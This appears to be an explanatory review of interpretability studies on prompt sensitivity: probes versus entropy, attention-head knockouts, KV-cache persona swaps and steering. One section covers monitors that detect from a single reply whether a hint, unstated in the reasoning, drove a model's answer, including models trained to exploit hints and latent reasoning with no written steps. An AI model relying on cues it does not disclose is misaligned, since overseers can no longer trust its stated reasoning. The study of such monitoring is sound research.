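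The comparison slightly favours the probe, because layer 18 was the best of 28 layers tested and the interval doesn't account for that choice. A version that reads only one prompt, as a user would normally have, reached 0.747 at its best layer. The probe trained on correctness did as well as the one trained on sensitivity, so much of the signal may reflect how hard a problem is for the model. Removing the part of the signal that correctness explained lowered the sensitivity probe's AUROC only to 0.738, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

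It is unclear whether the probe works outside the kinds of problem it was trained on. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, such as thermodynamics, the AUROC was 0.750. Training on shuffled labels gave an average of 0.734, so the result was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.368). Shuffled labels should normally give about 0.5, and this test can't count for or against the probe until the unusually high value is explained. Another test suggests poor transfer, because a probe trained on details with other units scored 0.451 on details with the same units as the answer, slightly worse than guessing.

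In a third test, a fixed probe scored 0.820 on 15 families written after training, but this result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the families changed the units and five mentioned an unrelated quantity. Eight families in the first group were sensitive but only two in the second, so a predictor that used only the group would score 0.70. The probe scored 0.69 within the first group and 0.67 within the second, and both groups are too small for a reliable estimate.

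### Knocking out the heads

Probes can predict sensitivity without identifying its cause, so Mishra and colleagues also knocked out attention heads. They chose 20 strongly sensitive families in which the irrelevant detail had the same units as the answer, and scored each knockout by the share of the original fall it removed. Knocking out four heads in layer 16 of Qwen gave an average score of 1.87. Knocking out head 11 alone gave 1.85, while random changes of the same size gave 0.02. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed, going from 70.0% to 71.3%, which is evidence against general damage to the model.

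A score of 1 would mean that the fall had disappeared, so 1.87 means that it reversed. For example, if the correct answer originally lost 4 nats, it now gains about 3.5 relative to the first version. Mishra and colleagues also report a score of 0.97 after capping every family at 1, but the cap hides this reversal. The knockout is good evidence that head 11 controls how the detail affects Qwen's answer, but it doesn't remove the detail's effect, as a repair should.

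The result also did not carry over reliably to other models. In Llama, the average score was 1.75, but the 95% interval ran from −3.46 to 6.65, partly because dividing by a small original fall makes the score unstable. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average score was 0.09. Within Qwen, the same four heads worked for families with details in other units but had little effect in four of the five unit-conversion families tested. Researchers may therefore need to search separately in each model for the internal cause of even one kind of sensitivity.

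### Four combinations

Two runs can have similar or different activations and similar or different outputs, which gives four combinations.

| Activations | Outputs | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The phrase has little effect |
| Similar | Different | The internal measure gives little weight to the part that determines the output |
| Different | Similar | Later layers ignore the change, or the answer's lead absorbs it |
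| Different | Different | The internal change causes the new output or only accompanies it |

Similar activations can produce opposite answers. Suppose the activations in two runs are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B is three times the second coordinate. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but A is about 20 times as likely as B in the first run and about one-twentieth as likely in the second.

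Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a milder version of this. They compared the activations of words such as "mouse" in sentences about an animal and a computer device. In three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters, the cosine distance between the two meanings rose until the middle layers and then fell. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle and 0.48 in the late ones. But the KL divergence between the next-word predictions, read with the logit lens, kept growing and was greatest in the late layers.

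"Convergent" is a strong word for this result. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the late layers, the median distance was only 0.19 for this control, compared with 0.48 for the two meanings of an ambiguous word, so the meanings were still far apart. The rise in KL divergence may also come partly from the lens, whose predictions tend to become more definite in later layers.

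Copying a late activation from one sentence into the other made about 95% of the ten most probable next words match those of the source sentence. Scott and colleagues take this as evidence that the late activations still carry the distinction. An overlap this high suggests that they read the prediction at the patched word itself, where a late patch is nearly the same as swapping the outputs. In some of their sentences, the clue also comes too late. In "The bank of the river was muddy", causal attention prevents the activation at "bank" from reflecting the river. The study is still a useful warning that the cosine distance between paired runs can shrink over the same layers in which the runs' predictions diverge.

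Internal changes that look equally large can also lead to different outputs. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct why a sourdough starter had died and told it to answer as a terse nurse. As it wrote, they replaced its KV cache in chosen layers with the cache from a run in which it answered as an anxious programming student.

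| Layers replaced | Alignment of values | Shift at layer 28 | Student's expressions per 100 words | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 20 | 0.89 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21 to 31 | 0.84 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

The alignment is the cosine similarity of the cached values to the student run minus their similarity to the nurse run. The shift compares how far the layer-28 activation is from typical activations for each persona, and it is positive when the activation is closer to the student's. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total, so it falls when the model repeats itself. Replacing all layers produced phrases such as "three months, three months, three months", while replacing only the middle layers mostly avoided this repetition. Replacing layers 1 to 8 gave an alignment of 0.91 in those layers, but the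 output contained almost none of the student's expressions.

The high alignment is built into the method, because the intervention overwrites the values in the replaced layers with those from the student run, which makes their similarity to that run 1. The shift at layer 28 is better evidence, because it was almost the same in all three rows although the text differed considerably. A replaced cache also contains traces of the words the student had already written, but when Sun and colleagues made both runs process identical words, the activations still shifted towards the student by 2.4 to 3.6. However, the study used one question, one pair of personas and ten replies per condition. The expressions it counted include "um" and "oh no", which a model that is breaking down might also repeat. The study gives reasonable evidence that movement along one internal scale doesn't determine the quality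 of the text, but weak evidence about personas in general.

The reverse disagreement occurs when a property can be read from the activations but changing it there does not affect the output. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realisation effect, in which people take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They wrote matched prompts about open and settled outcomes and averaged the difference in layer 18 activations of Gemma 3 4B over 756 pairs. The resulting direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts.

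Walsh and Barkett then added the direction to the activations at the last token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. At all five strengths, the median change in both choices was zero. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open", so the small increase didn't depend on which way they pushed. Without steering, the model wagered 84 francs more for each standard deviation that a prompt lay further towards "settled". This difference fell to 5 francs, and was no longer significant, after they controlled for features of the prompt such as its topic and the amount of money. Within matched pairs, the difference in activations was almost unrelated to the difference in wagers (r = 0.07) or risk (r = 0.001).

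The within-pair result is stronger evidence than the failed steering. In a separate check with a closely related direction, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as paper or realised. Steering raised the share labelled "realised" only from 14% to 20%, and the model's accuracy was near chance with or without steering. Steering that hardly changes the direct judgment is a weak test of whether that judgment affects a wager. The direction was also a simple difference between averages, which worked much less well than a trained direction in Mo and colleagues' experiments. Gemma may therefore still use the distinction in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

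### Detecting reliance on a hint

Internal measures may have a clearer advantage when only one run is available. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell from a single reply that a hint had changed the answer. They ran each model with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to the hinted one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint.

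The hint always contained the correct answer. This makes the monitor's task harder, because a model that gives the hinted answer may have found it independently. If the hint were wrong, a monitor could check whether the model's answer matched it, since the models seldom reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

Ferreira and colleagues compared models that answer directly, models that write out their reasoning, and models with a latent chain of thought, which replaces the written steps with a few vectors fed back into the network. A probe on the activations at the answer tokens was the most consistent monitor across tasks and kinds of reasoning. Monitors that read the written reasoning could match the probe on mathematics problems. If the steps lead to 50 but the reply ends with the hinted answer of 60, the mismatch shows the hint's influence. These monitors did less well on everyday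 questions, which lack this check because several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same answer.

A latent chain of thought leaves no written steps to compare with the answer. Training a monitor on the vectors translated back into words closed the gap for mathematics but not for everyday questions. The monitors also kept most of their accuracy on a new set of mathematics problems but lost more on new everyday questions. These results fit those in *Sycophantic Anchors*, where the better monitor depended on the model. Whether monitoring activations works better than monitoring text seems to depend on how much evidence the hint leaves in the text.

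The models were versions of Llama with about one billion parameters, which Ferreira and colleagues trained further to exploit hints. Some hardly used hints before this training. One latent model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the correct answer was in the prompt, but rose to 94.5% after the extra training. Reliance acquired this way may be easier to detect than reliance from ordinary training. None of the monitors used the entropy of the output or the probability of the answer, so the study doesn't show that activations were necessary. DECOY suggests that a monitor built on output probabilities could have performed nearly as well.

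### When internal measures are worth the cost

The strongest argument for internal measures is that they can identify a cause, as they did in the Qwen knockout. The search can be worth the effort if somebody intends to repair the model or predict which other phrases will work through the same mechanism. It may have to be repeated for each new model, as the results for Llama and DeepSeek suggest.

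The case for measuring activations is weaker when an effect is too small to flip the answer, because the answer gap usually shows such effects too. Activations are more useful when there is no clean run to compare with, or when the effect does not yet show in any probability, for instance while a phrase influences an intermediate token that the model will use later.

Next-token entropy comes from the same pass through the prompt as the internal measures, so it could also provide a warning before the model answers. Internal measures might have a larger advantage with models that reason first, because the first token these models generate begins the reasoning and may carry little information about the answer. DECOY doesn't settle this, since Mishra and colleagues scored even the reasoning-trained DeepSeek model at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

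A monitor's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. At a threshold where 10% of stable families trigger a warning, the DECOY probe misses 71% of sensitive families and entropy misses 64%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions in ordinary use are sensitive. The probe would flag about 14 of them and entropy about 18, and each would also raise 95 false alarms. Entropy would be the better choice at this false-alarm rate despite its lower AUROC, though the difference could be due to chance.

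Mishra and colleagues recommend testing every internal monitor against a trained output measure on the same items and reporting an interval for the difference. Many probe studies compare the probe only with random directions or the words of the prompt. In the second of these comparisons, the DECOY probe led by 0.11, more than three times its unresolved lead over entropy. A fair test should also give both monitors the same training labels. It should hold out whole kinds of problem, because 71% of the DECOY families shared a template group with families used in training. If a probe doesn't beat entropy under those conditions, there is little reason to use it for warnings, although the same activations may still help to find the cause.
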